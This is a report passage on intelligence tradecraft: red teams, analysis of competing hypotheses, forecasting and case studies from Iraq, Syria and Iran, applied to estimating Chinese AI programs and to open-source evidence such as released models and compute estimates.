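An agency can attach a precise probability to a judgment that nobody has seriously questioned. The 2004 law therefore required the DNI to make agencies challenge their own conclusions, a practice known as alternative analysis. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), written for RAND, reported that the agencies had used such techniques much more since the Iraq failure but had made little effort to find out whether they worked.

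### How the techniques work

The name "red team" covers two jobs. Some red teams play the adversary. For example, a few analysts who know China well might take the part of a Chinese laboratory director and decide what to publish, what to hide and where to put the chips. This should help protect the agency from mirror-imaging. Other red teams challenge their colleagues' draft estimates by looking for weak evidence and missing explanations.

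A devil's advocate builds the strongest case against the prevailing judgment, whether or not he believes it. If his colleagues think a guarded building houses a secret AI laboratory, he might argue that it is a bank's data center and try to explain the guards and power lines that way. If his explanation is nearly as good as theirs, they should be less confident. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups defend different conclusions.

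In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything that must be true for their judgment to hold, challenge each item, and keep only those they can defend. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the US government's 2009 handbook, illustrates this with the 2002 hunt for the Washington-area sniper. Investigators narrowed their search too early to a lone white man in a white van, when the killers were actually a man and a teenager in a blue car.

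A key assumptions check can expose either an overestimate or an underestimate of a rival's capabilities. Suppose an estimate puts China's best model six months behind America's. It may assume that Chinese laboratories release their best models and that their test scores are honest. The gap is smaller than six months if the laboratories are holding back better models, and larger if they trained their models on the test questions.

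Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark how well each item fits each explanation. They discard items that fit all the explanations equally well. They favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, because evidence that supports one explanation often supports others too. Finally, they check whether their conclusion depends on one or two items and list future observations that would change their minds.

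The table below applies ACH to Iraq's aluminum tubes. A score of 0 means the evidence fits the explanation, 1 means it fits somewhat poorly, and 2 means it fits very poorly. The scores are only illustrative.

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for artillery rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The aluminum alloy was strong enough for centrifuges, but rocket makers used it too | 0 | 0 |
| UN sanctions banned the purchase, whatever its purpose | 0 | 0 |
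| The tubes had the same length and diameter as the casing of a rocket Iraq already made | 1 | 0 |
| The walls were much thicker than those of modern centrifuges | 2 | 0 |
| The tubes had a coating that centrifuge builders would probably have to remove | 1 | 0 |
| Iraq asked for greater precision than the rocket seemed to need | 0 | 1 |
| Total evidence against | 4 | 1 |

The alloy and the illegal purchase looked suspicious, but they don't help distinguish between the two explanations. The remaining evidence favors rockets. However, the CIA's analysts thought the tubes resembled a centrifuge design from the 1950s and put great weight on their unusual precision. If they had scored the walls and the coating 0 for centrifuges and the precision 2 for rockets, the totals would have been 1 for centrifuges and 2 for rockets, and the table would have favored centrifuges. Even without settling the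 argument, ACH might have shown everyone that much of it depended on wall thickness, which a centrifuge engineer could have judged.

### Who should do the challenging

In Recommendation 7, the Robb-Silberman Commission asked the DNI to encourage alternative hypotheses as a routine part of analysis. It also called for offices dedicated to independent analysis, but did not want to leave dissent to them. According to *Analysis*, an office responsible only for dissenting would risk losing credibility over time, and good analysts would not want to work there. The Commission also feared it would eventually develop its own biases.

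The commissioners preferred to assign red-team and devil's advocate work to different people case by case, so that nobody would always be the critic. Yet they praised a standing CIA unit that wrote speculative "red cell" papers, some of them at odds with the conventional view. They said the unit had been especially valuable on Libya, for reasons they could not make public. A permanent office can evidently be useful, at least while it is fairly new. The commissioners also wanted agencies to teach alternative analysis in the first training course for new analysts.

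If the assignment is temporary, the few analysts who could challenge an estimate of a Chinese AI program would have to return to work with the colleagues they had criticized. People may also discount an objection if they know someone was told to make it. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. In academic studies that Artner and colleagues reviewed, a devil's advocate sometimes increased confidence in the favored view, perhaps because the group felt it had dealt with the objections.

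An agency should look for someone who actually doubts the estimate before it appoints a devil's advocate. In 2002 the Energy Department's specialists already doubted the CIA's interpretation of Iraq's aluminum tubes, so the government did not need to assign anyone to argue against it.

### What experiments have found about ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of training and then used the method, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

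The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

Only 12% of the trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the untrained group. These shares are base rates, which indicate how likely each answer is before anyone looks at the evidence, and ACH gives no guidance on using them. The Acanda, a hostile tribe, made up 5% of the population, and the probability that the man was one of them was 8%. The published figures imply that an analyst who ignored the base rates but weighed everything else perfectly would have put it at about 35%, roughly the same as for the Conda.

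A rival's secret AI breakthrough is also a rare and alarming possibility. An analyst who used ACH without asking how often such breakthroughs happen could easily err toward the worst case.

Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method fully. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as their instructions required, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. However, fifteen checked how sensitive their conclusion was to a change in assumptions, compared with only one untrained analyst. That could be a benefit, although it didn't lead to more correct answers here.

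Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH is unlikely to help with messy problems if it does not help with a tidy one. This is plausible but not certain. The experimenters supplied all four possible answers, so they could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, as analysts missed the possibility that Iraq's weapons no longer existed.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that the ACH group's probabilities in the same experiment were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. They improved accuracy substantially by mathematically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, then averaging them across analysts.

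*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) criticizes the techniques more broadly, arguing that training in them treats bias as if it ran in only one direction. Analysts who constantly hear warnings about overconfidence may become underconfident, and their managers may never notice. The paper also argues that the techniques could increase noise, meaning differences between judgments that have nothing to do with the evidence. In ACH, for example, one analyst may call a report "consistent" with a secret laboratory because such a laboratory would probably produce reports like it, while another may mean that the report makes a secret laboratory likely. These two probabilities can differ greatly when secret laboratories are rare.

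### How analysts use the techniques

Artner and colleagues read 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen used or mentioned structured techniques: six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 National Intelligence Council products, and eight of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. Many of the others assumed that current trends would continue, and one council memo depended on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge.

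The reviewers did not check whose judgments were right, and called their sample too small for general conclusions. The earlier experiments they describe had mixed results. In a 2000 study of military analysts, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no background in intelligence. In two experiments by Philip Tetlock, writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. A detailed story about a Chinese breakthrough could make such a breakthrough seem more likely than it is, although agencies mostly use scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures.

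Some researchers are more favorable. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, found moderate to strong evidence for three of 12 core techniques, though a third of the analysts he surveyed never used any. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are worthwhile even if they improve accuracy only modestly, because they leave a record that reviewers can check. This seems right, provided the record matches the analyst's reasoning. In the British experiment, the record did not match even the final conclusion for nine of the 25 trained analysts.

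### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments offer better evidence about accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran a competition to predict hundreds of world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, with or without training. Tetlock helped lead the project, and his book with Dan Gardner, *Superforecasting* (2015), reports that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. In its second year, the project beat the tournament's control group by 78%.

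In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the tournament data to study why some forecasters did better, and found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all helped partly by reducing noise. An agency can reduce noise with little effort by having several analysts write down their odds independently before they discuss them, then averaging the results. If the analysts talk first, the most senior or most alarmed may influence everyone else.

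The tournament questions had clear answers, usually within months. A question about a rival's secret AI program may not have one, and there may be no similar cases from which to calculate a base rate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that people can still use Bayesian methods by starting with rough odds and revising them according to how much more likely each new piece of evidence would be if the program existed than if it did not.

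*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes combining forecasting methods with the older structured techniques. In an estimate of Chinese AI, analysts could use a key assumptions check to find the important questions and then forecast the answers separately.

### AI as the challenger

AI tools can produce objections much faster than a human red team. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that these tools make it practical to test competing hypotheses on a large scale. The experimental evidence is still limited and comes mostly from fields other than intelligence.

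In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 AI models 988 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and accident investigation, with the experts' conclusions removed, and asked them to propose explanations worth investigating. Another AI model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked those from three of the models above the hypotheses taken from the experts' reports. Structured analytic techniques helped some models more than others. These results suggest that AI could help an analyst find a neglected explanation, but the judge rated the quality of the hypotheses, not whether they were true.

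AI might also make it easier for junior analysts to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), groups with junior members discussed decisions with an AI devil's advocate. One junior participant said the AI made it feel less lonely to hold a different opinion. But participants described the AI's effect on the decisions as subtle, and some doubted that it was worth the extra mental effort.

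*GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that lets an analyst set out two competing judgments and compare them with a collection of documents. The paper evaluates the tool through sample scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether people find it useful but not whether it makes their estimates more accurate. If an analyst asks the tool for ways a rival could be hiding an AI program, it will probably supply dozens, and there is a risk that the length of the list will make him more worried even though he has learned nothing new about the rival.

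### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders challenge the agencies' view of Soviet strategic forces. Critics had accused the agencies of underestimating Moscow, with some reason, since estimates in the 1960s had predicted fewer long-range missiles than the Soviets built. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, examined Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and most of its members already distrusted détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow.

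Team B concluded that the agencies had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. Anne Cahn studied the declassified reports and described some of the results in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). The panel expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway because they had worked on the problem for so long.

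Team B had access to secret intelligence and Pipes was an expert on Russia, but the exercise still went wrong, largely because of how officials chose the members. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. No comparable panel argued that the agencies were overestimating the Soviets, so the exercise could hardly have made the official view less alarming. That year's National Intelligence Estimate was gloomier than earlier ones, though officials disagreed about how much the outsiders had influenced it.

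Someone could easily repeat this mistake with AI. A panel that believes China is secretly ahead would find many gaps in an estimate that China is behind, because every estimate of a secret program has gaps. The panel might then assume that the gaps hide what it fears, as Team B did with the submarine detectors.

### The review before the bin Laden raid

In 2011 the prevailing view was that Osama bin Laden was very likely in the Abbottabad compound. The CIA's lead analyst put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), Morell told President Obama that analysts had had more evidence for Iraq's weapons than they had for bin Laden's presence.

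Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center and had been on the staff of the Robb-Silberman Commission, asked for a further review by analysts who had not worked on the case. Peter Bergen reports in *Manhunt* (2012) that Leiter did not want a later commission to find that nobody had challenged the intelligence. The reviewers' lowest estimate was 40%. Leiter told Obama that even this was far better than anything the government had had in ten years.

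The review widened the range of probabilities that Obama heard and moved the estimates further from the truth, since bin Laden was there. One result is not enough to judge who reasoned best, and 40% may have been a fair reading of circumstantial evidence. But the memory of Iraq may also have made some officials too cautious. The review still helped Obama, because he learned that the case for the raid did not depend on accepting the CIA's highest figure.

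### Which way a challenge pushes

Challenging an estimate can correct a worst-case error only when the prevailing view is the more alarming one. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a rival has a secret frontier AI program. A devil's advocate who persuades an agency to lower its estimate from 40% to 20% reduces its error from 30 points to 10. But if the agency had correctly said 10%, an equally persuasive critic who argued it up to 30% would have created a worst-case error of 20 points.

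In 2002 almost everyone wrongly believed that Iraq had the weapons, so most serious challenges would have moved the American estimate in the right direction. An agency cannot be sure that challenges to its current estimate of Chinese AI would do the same. It should appoint two challengers with similar expertise and give them the same evidence. One should argue that the program is larger or more advanced than the draft suggests, and the other that it is smaller or less advanced. The analysts should change their odds only if a challenger offers new evidence, a better explanation or a base rate they had ignored.

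The agency should also commit to this review before anyone knows what the draft will conclude. Otherwise an official who dislikes a reassuring estimate can demand a red team, accept its more frightening answer, and claim to have followed good practice.

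## Estimates of Syria's and Iran's nuclear programs after the reforms

In 2007 American intelligence agencies had to assess suspected nuclear weapons programs in Syria and Iran. Most of the reforms were in place by then, so these cases are the closest tests of whether the agencies could answer the kind of question they had got wrong in 2002. They assessed Iran's program again in 2025 and 2026, but the president did not accept their conclusions.

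### The reactor at al-Kibar

From about 2001, American agencies had information that North Korean nuclear organizations were cooperating with senior Syrian officials, and by 2003 they thought this cooperation was probably nuclear. In 2005 they picked up signs of a joint project in eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a site they called al-Kibar. Thin outer walls and a false roof hid its shape, and it had no power lines or visible cooling system, so nobody could tell from above what it was for. Officials gave reporters this account in April 2008 (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*).

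The decisive evidence came from Israel. In March 2007, agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, raided the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and took about three dozen photographs from his computer, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012). The photographs showed the inside of the building, North Korean workers, and a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea, the only country that had built reactors of that type in the previous 35 years.

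President Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." CIA analysts compared the photographs with satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. Government imagery analysts, Energy Department scientists and an outside expert on nuclear proliferation also examined the photographs. A CIA red team concluded that if the building was not a nuclear reactor, it was a fake one. The agencies had done much less to check the claims of the refugee who described Iraq's mobile laboratories, though those claims also came through a foreign service.

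The agencies gave Bush four judgments, each with its own level of confidence.

| Judgment | Confidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs of the inside that matched satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High | Years of information about visits, contacts and purchases |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after later events | The design, and the presence of North Korean nuclear officials in the area |
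| The reactor was meant to make plutonium for weapons | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the other parts of a weapons program |

One of the briefers explained that the last rating reflected how little direct evidence the officials had, not how sure they were. They believed that the reactor was for weapons, after considering electricity and research and finding that neither explanation fit. But they had not found a reprocessing plant, which Syria would need to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, or any work on a warhead.

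An agency could usefully divide an AI estimate in the same way. It might have high confidence that a building holds 100,000 advanced chips, medium confidence that a particular laboratory uses them, and low confidence that the government wants them for a decisive lead. But it should also give a probability for each judgment. According to participants who described the briefing to the journalist Bob Woodward, CIA director Michael Hayden gave Bush a confidence level for every point but no probabilities.

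### Why Bush did not strike

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. Bush discussed this with his advisers on June 17, 2007, and only Vice President Dick Cheney was in favor, according to The Jewish Chronicle. In July, Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. He said he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program".

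Makovsky writes that after Bush heard the words "low confidence", he no longer felt he had the political cover for a preemptive strike. But Bush had other reasons not to strike. According to Ynet, he wrote in his memoir that bombing without warning would cause "severe blowback". His secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, feared a wider war, and few of his senior advisers wanted a third conflict in the region. The estimate probably strengthened a decision Bush was already inclined to make.

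Hayden may also have influenced the decision deliberately. In Woodward's account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Hayden later told others that he had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike because the intelligence was weak. The CIA specialists on the case had a commemorative coin made with the words "No core/No war". Everything Hayden told Bush seems to have been accurate, but choosing what to emphasize in order to influence a decision is a mild form of politicization, whichever decision it favors.

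Jeffrey Lewis, the nonproliferation expert who wrote the article, could not understand why anyone was reassured that no reprocessing plant had been found. Syria might have hidden one. How reassuring the failed search should have been depends on how likely the agencies were to find a plant if one existed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 90% chance of a weapons program and assumes that any such program would have a plant. If the agencies would find an existing plant only 30% of the time, a failed search lowers the chance of a weapons program to about 86%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%. The same calculation applies when analysts find no secret AI training run. A failed search is fairly good evidence against a giant data center but very weak evidence against a new training method.

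Other critics thought the agencies had been too cautious for years. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had all taken part in the administration's debate, recall in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011) that Cheney had asked repeatedly about reports of North Korean nuclear officials in Syria, and that analysts had low confidence in any nuclear cooperation until the photographs arrived. Their account is compatible with the briefers' claim that analysts had thought the contacts "probably" nuclear since 2003, because analysts can judge something likely and still have low confidence in that judgment. Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, later called the late discovery "a significant failure on the part of U.S. intelligence agencies" in a passage of his memoir quoted by All Israel News.

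Syria had probably started building the al-Kibar reactor in 2001, and by August 2007 it was perhaps weeks or months from operating. The reformed agencies did not exaggerate what they knew about the reactor, but without Israel's burglary they might well have missed it until it was running.

Olmert did not wait for Bush's diplomacy, and early on September 6, 2007, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the building, killing at least ten workers. American officials said that Israel had neither asked for nor received their permission. According to Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing* (2018), Israel stayed silent so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could deny everything and would not feel forced to retaliate, and it took public responsibility only in 2018. When the Syrians blew up the ruins in October 2007, they exposed heavy concrete structures that matched the photographs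 of the reactor.

The U.S. and Israeli governments agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about what to do. Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, so it was willing to act on a judgment that U.S. intelligence agencies held with only low confidence.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. By June 2007 the NIC had nearly finished a new estimate that mostly repeated this judgment. Then the agencies obtained significant new intelligence, and the NIC stopped to reconsider. The best account of what followed is Treverton's case study for the CIA's history center, *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013).

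The analysts checked the new information against what they already had and reexamined the older material in light of it. They worried especially that Iran had planted the new material to deceive them. Hayden spent several afternoons making the two officials responsible for the estimate prove their case. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the NIC, also had his analytic standards staff review the draft independently. The final version had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes and an annex on alternative interpretations of the new intelligence.

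The published summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), describes two other changes. The heads of the collection agencies now had to formally assess the credibility of their own sources. The analysts also stated that they did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons. Before the Iraq war, almost nobody had questioned the assumption that Saddam Hussein wanted them.

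The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003, and with moderate confidence that the program had not restarted by mid-2007. They had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. The Energy Department and the NIC were less sure than the others that the halt covered the whole program. The summary recorded this disagreement beside the main judgment, where a busy reader would see it.

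### The opening sentence

The trouble came from the first clause, which stated that Iran had halted "its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined the program as warhead design and secret uranium conversion or enrichment. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment, the main target of American policy and United Nations sanctions. Making enough enriched uranium also determined how soon Iran could have a bomb. The agencies had barely changed their estimate of when that might happen, and still thought 2010 to 2015 most likely. The key judgments never explained why enrichment mattered more than warhead design.

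The agency heads opened with the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons program because it was the most important change and because the new ICD 203 required analysts to point out changed judgments. The rule was sensible, but it helped make the opening misleading. The agency heads had also expected only experts to read the estimate. They decided on November 27 not to publish the key judgments, but Bush released them on December 3, partly because he expected them to leak. The agency heads should have foreseen that the judgments might become public, since Congress had already asked for an unclassified summary, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out.

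A safer opening would have been "Iran is still enriching uranium, the slowest step toward a bomb, but it stopped designing a warhead in 2003." Analysts could easily repeat the mistake with AI. If a Chinese laboratory canceled a secret training run but kept adding chips, an estimate that began "China has halted its secret AI program" would mislead anyone who read no further.

The estimate seemed to undercut the argument for attacking Iran and the campaign for sanctions. Bush wrote that it had "a big impact—and not a good one", and that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions weakened. The Heritage Foundation's Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, complained that publishing it had eased the pressure that the agencies believed had caused the halt. It is much harder to say whether the estimate prevented a war. Some members of Congress had feared that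 Bush was preparing one, but he had just declined to bomb a single undefended building in Syria.

Bush also wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid another Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. John Bolton, his former ambassador to the United Nations, suspected that the agencies might have been trying to influence policy. Treverton found Bolton's criticism of the opening "overheated but not wrong". The analysts seem to have been right on the substance, though. Intelligence chiefs repeated the main finding through early 2012, and new information tended to confirm it. Confirmation from outside the agencies would be better, but Iran's own denials are little help because it never admitted having had a weapons program.

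The agencies' judgment about Iran's motives was less well supported. They had high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons program mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear work. Henry Kissinger suggested instead that Iran stopped because American troops had just overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq. The summary gave readers little basis for choosing between these explanations, and a leader's reasons are usually harder to establish than whether a project has stopped.

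In 2005 the agencies had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they said they did not know whether it intended to. A president who reads that an agency has high confidence in its view of a rival's AI program should not assume that the view will last.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

More than 17 years later, the agencies still believed Iran had not resumed the work. On March 25, 2025, then-DNI Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the program he suspended in 2003 (quoted in FactCheck.org, *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*). She also warned that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

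Israel attacked Iran that June. On June 17 reporters asked President Trump about Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied, calling Iran "very close" to having a weapon, according to Axios' *Trump dismisses Gabbard's testimony on Iran nukes* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump at odds with Gabbard and intelligence community on Iran’s nuclear pursuit* (2025) noted that his view matched Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's reason for attacking. On June 21 American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

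Gabbard maintained that she and Trump were saying the same thing. Their positions can be compatible, because a country can be close to being able to build a bomb without having decided to build one. But Trump also said Iran had been "weeks away" from a bomb. Experts thought a usable weapon would have taken from months to two years, according to Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact.

The disagreement sharpened the following year. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and Trump cited an "imminent threat", according to NDTV's *'Iran Wasn't Restarting Nuclear Program'* (2026). In written testimony submitted to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18, Gabbard stated that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no efforts since then to rebuild it (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026).

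Gabbard left that passage out of her spoken remarks. She told Senator Mark Warner that time was running short, and he accused her of omitting what contradicted the president. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she later confirmed the written version reflected the agencies' assessment. Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article citing CNN, reported that she said in her spoken remarks that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear sites before the war. She also told senators that Iran still intended to rebuild its enrichment program. The statements may be compatible if Iran was repairing something else, but she gave no details.

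None of them supports the claim that Iran was weeks from a bomb, but they do not settle the matter. The written testimony did not mention the uranium that Iran had enriched before the 2025 strikes, and the White House argued that Iran's nuclear stockpiles were part of the threat. The secret assessments that Trump received before the war could also have been either more or less alarming than what Gabbard told Congress three weeks into it.

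Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that before the war Gabbard delivered an assessment that killing Khamenei could bring a more extreme government to power and speed up Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons. The attacks killed him. The report appeared in August, after Gabbard had left office, and the sources may have wanted to protect her reputation or the agencies'. If the report is accurate, Trump knew of the risk and accepted it, as presidents are entitled to do.

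### What an estimate can and cannot do

At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the agencies had judged Iran to be an "imminent nuclear threat". She answered that only the president could determine what was imminent, according to a transcript from Ossoff's office, *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*. At a House hearing the next day, she declined to say whether Iran had been weeks from a weapon, ABC News reported.

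She was partly right. "Imminent" combines a factual question, how soon Iran could have a bomb, with a policy question, whether that was soon enough to justify a war. The policy question is for the president and Congress to decide. But the agencies exist to answer the factual one, and by declining to answer it she left Congress unable to judge whether war was justified. "Decisive lead" combines the same two kinds of question. An agency should estimate how many months ahead a rival's AI is and what the rival could do with it, and leave elected officials to decide whether that is decisive.

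Bush and Trump both received estimates that did not support the most forceful option. Bush had started one war on bad intelligence and wanted his agencies to be sure before he risked another, while Trump was willing to rely on his own view. The Iran judgments of 2007 and March 2025 were both public, so publicity does not explain the difference. The reforms do not oblige a president to believe an estimate. If an agency reported that the evidence of a Chinese AI breakthrough was weak, it could therefore restrain a president who wanted the truth or a reason to wait, but it could do little to restrain one who had already made up his mind.

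The reforms could do even less about intelligence from an ally. Over the year to August 2026, Israel repeatedly warned the United States of Iranian plots to kill Trump, and American officials could not independently verify the warnings. Israeli officials took some of them directly to senior White House officials, according to Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026). The warnings may have been true. In 2007 the Mossad's director also took photographs of the Syrian reactor to the White House, but Bush gave his own agencies time to test them.

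A friendly government with a spy in a Chinese AI laboratory could do the same, and its report might be as reliable as the photographs of al-Kibar or as unreliable as the stories about Iraq's mobile laboratories. American analysts should tell the president which parts of the report they have confirmed. They should also estimate what the ally will do if Washington decides to wait, because the ally might sabotage the laboratory on its own, and China might think the United States was involved.

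## Open-source intelligence and what it shows of Chinese AI

American analysts could check part of an ally's report on a Chinese AI laboratory without spies, because Chinese laboratories publish papers and release models that anyone can test. In 2005 the Robb-Silberman Commission thought intelligence agencies were neglecting publicly available evidence. Researchers outside government have since become good at using such evidence to study AI programs, perhaps better than the agencies.

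### Twenty years of open-source reform

In 2005 the agencies had one organization for open-source work, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which specialized in foreign print, radio and television news. *Collection* pointed out that advanced research no longer happened only in huge government facilities. Small groups could do it in office parks or garages, where traditional spying might miss them. Public material could also help analysts interpret fragmentary secret reports and let officials defend a judgment without exposing a source.

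Under Recommendation 9, the DNI would create an Open Source Directorate in the CIA. The directorate would save many, if not most, of the world's online newspapers and periodicals every day, because most stayed on the internet only briefly.

The commissioners doubted that a new office would be enough. In *Analysis*, they complained that analysts who routinely received secret reports "too often see unclassified reporting as less important". They proposed placing about 50 specialists, whom they called "evange-analysts", in ordinary analytic offices to answer colleagues' questions and show them how to judge public sources. They expected the need for these specialists to fade as younger analysts arrived.

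The DNI set up the Open Source Center at the CIA in November 2005, building on the old broadcast service. In 2015 the CIA moved it into a new digital directorate and renamed it the Open Source Enterprise. In 2024 ODNI issued a strategy to make open-source intelligence a "first resort" for collectors and analysts, according to Federal News Network, which suggests that they still preferred secrets after both changes.

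ODNI also tightened its sourcing rules on December 2, 2024, when it signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which replaced a nonpublic 2017 document. Under the new standard, analysts must cite the public and commercial information they use, including AI-generated material, and describe each source's credibility. Agencies should also limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. ODNI (2025) lists the standard among its public records, so universities and companies can use it to train future analysts. The official who leads open-source work across the agencies called the standard the first of several necessary updates, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

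Careful citation could keep analysts from mistaking repetition for confirmation. Twenty articles about a Chinese breakthrough may all repeat one company's press release, and an analyst who has to trace each claim to its origin should notice this. But a rule about citing public sources does not make anyone look for them, and there is no published evidence that the rule has made estimates more accurate.

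Some reformers want a separate agency for open-source intelligence. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that open-source work will never get enough money or respect inside agencies whose main business is secrets. As of 2026, none of the 18 American intelligence organizations specializes in it. A separate agency could more easily hire AI researchers who cannot get a security clearance or don't want one, but its analysts might never see the secret reports that would show them which public clues matter. The commissioners had hoped instead that open sources would become so normal a part of intelligence work that even a directorate would be unnecessary.

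### What outsiders can see

Released models are the best public evidence. Many Chinese laboratories publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough hardware can then run it. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended (CAISI, 2026). It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure a mistake in the setup would not make the model look worse than it was.

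Analysts can use published papers to estimate how much computing went into a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (weights) the model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses 22 billion parameters at each step, and the company reported training it on about 36 trillion tokens. This gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists the same figure.

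Outsiders often know more about the computing behind Chinese models than about the computing behind American ones. Epoch AI rates several of its estimates for DeepSeek's models "confident", but it calls its figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and has none for most of Anthropic's and Google's recent models, because the American companies publish less.

Procurement notices from Chinese universities and state bodies can show what kind of chips a buyer wants, how many, and where they will go. But the notices describe plans rather than deliveries, and private companies usually don't have to publish them. Job advertisements can reveal a change of direction. DeepSeek, for example, has been moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's, and a sudden increase in advertisements for engineers who know Huawei's system would be an early sign of such a move.

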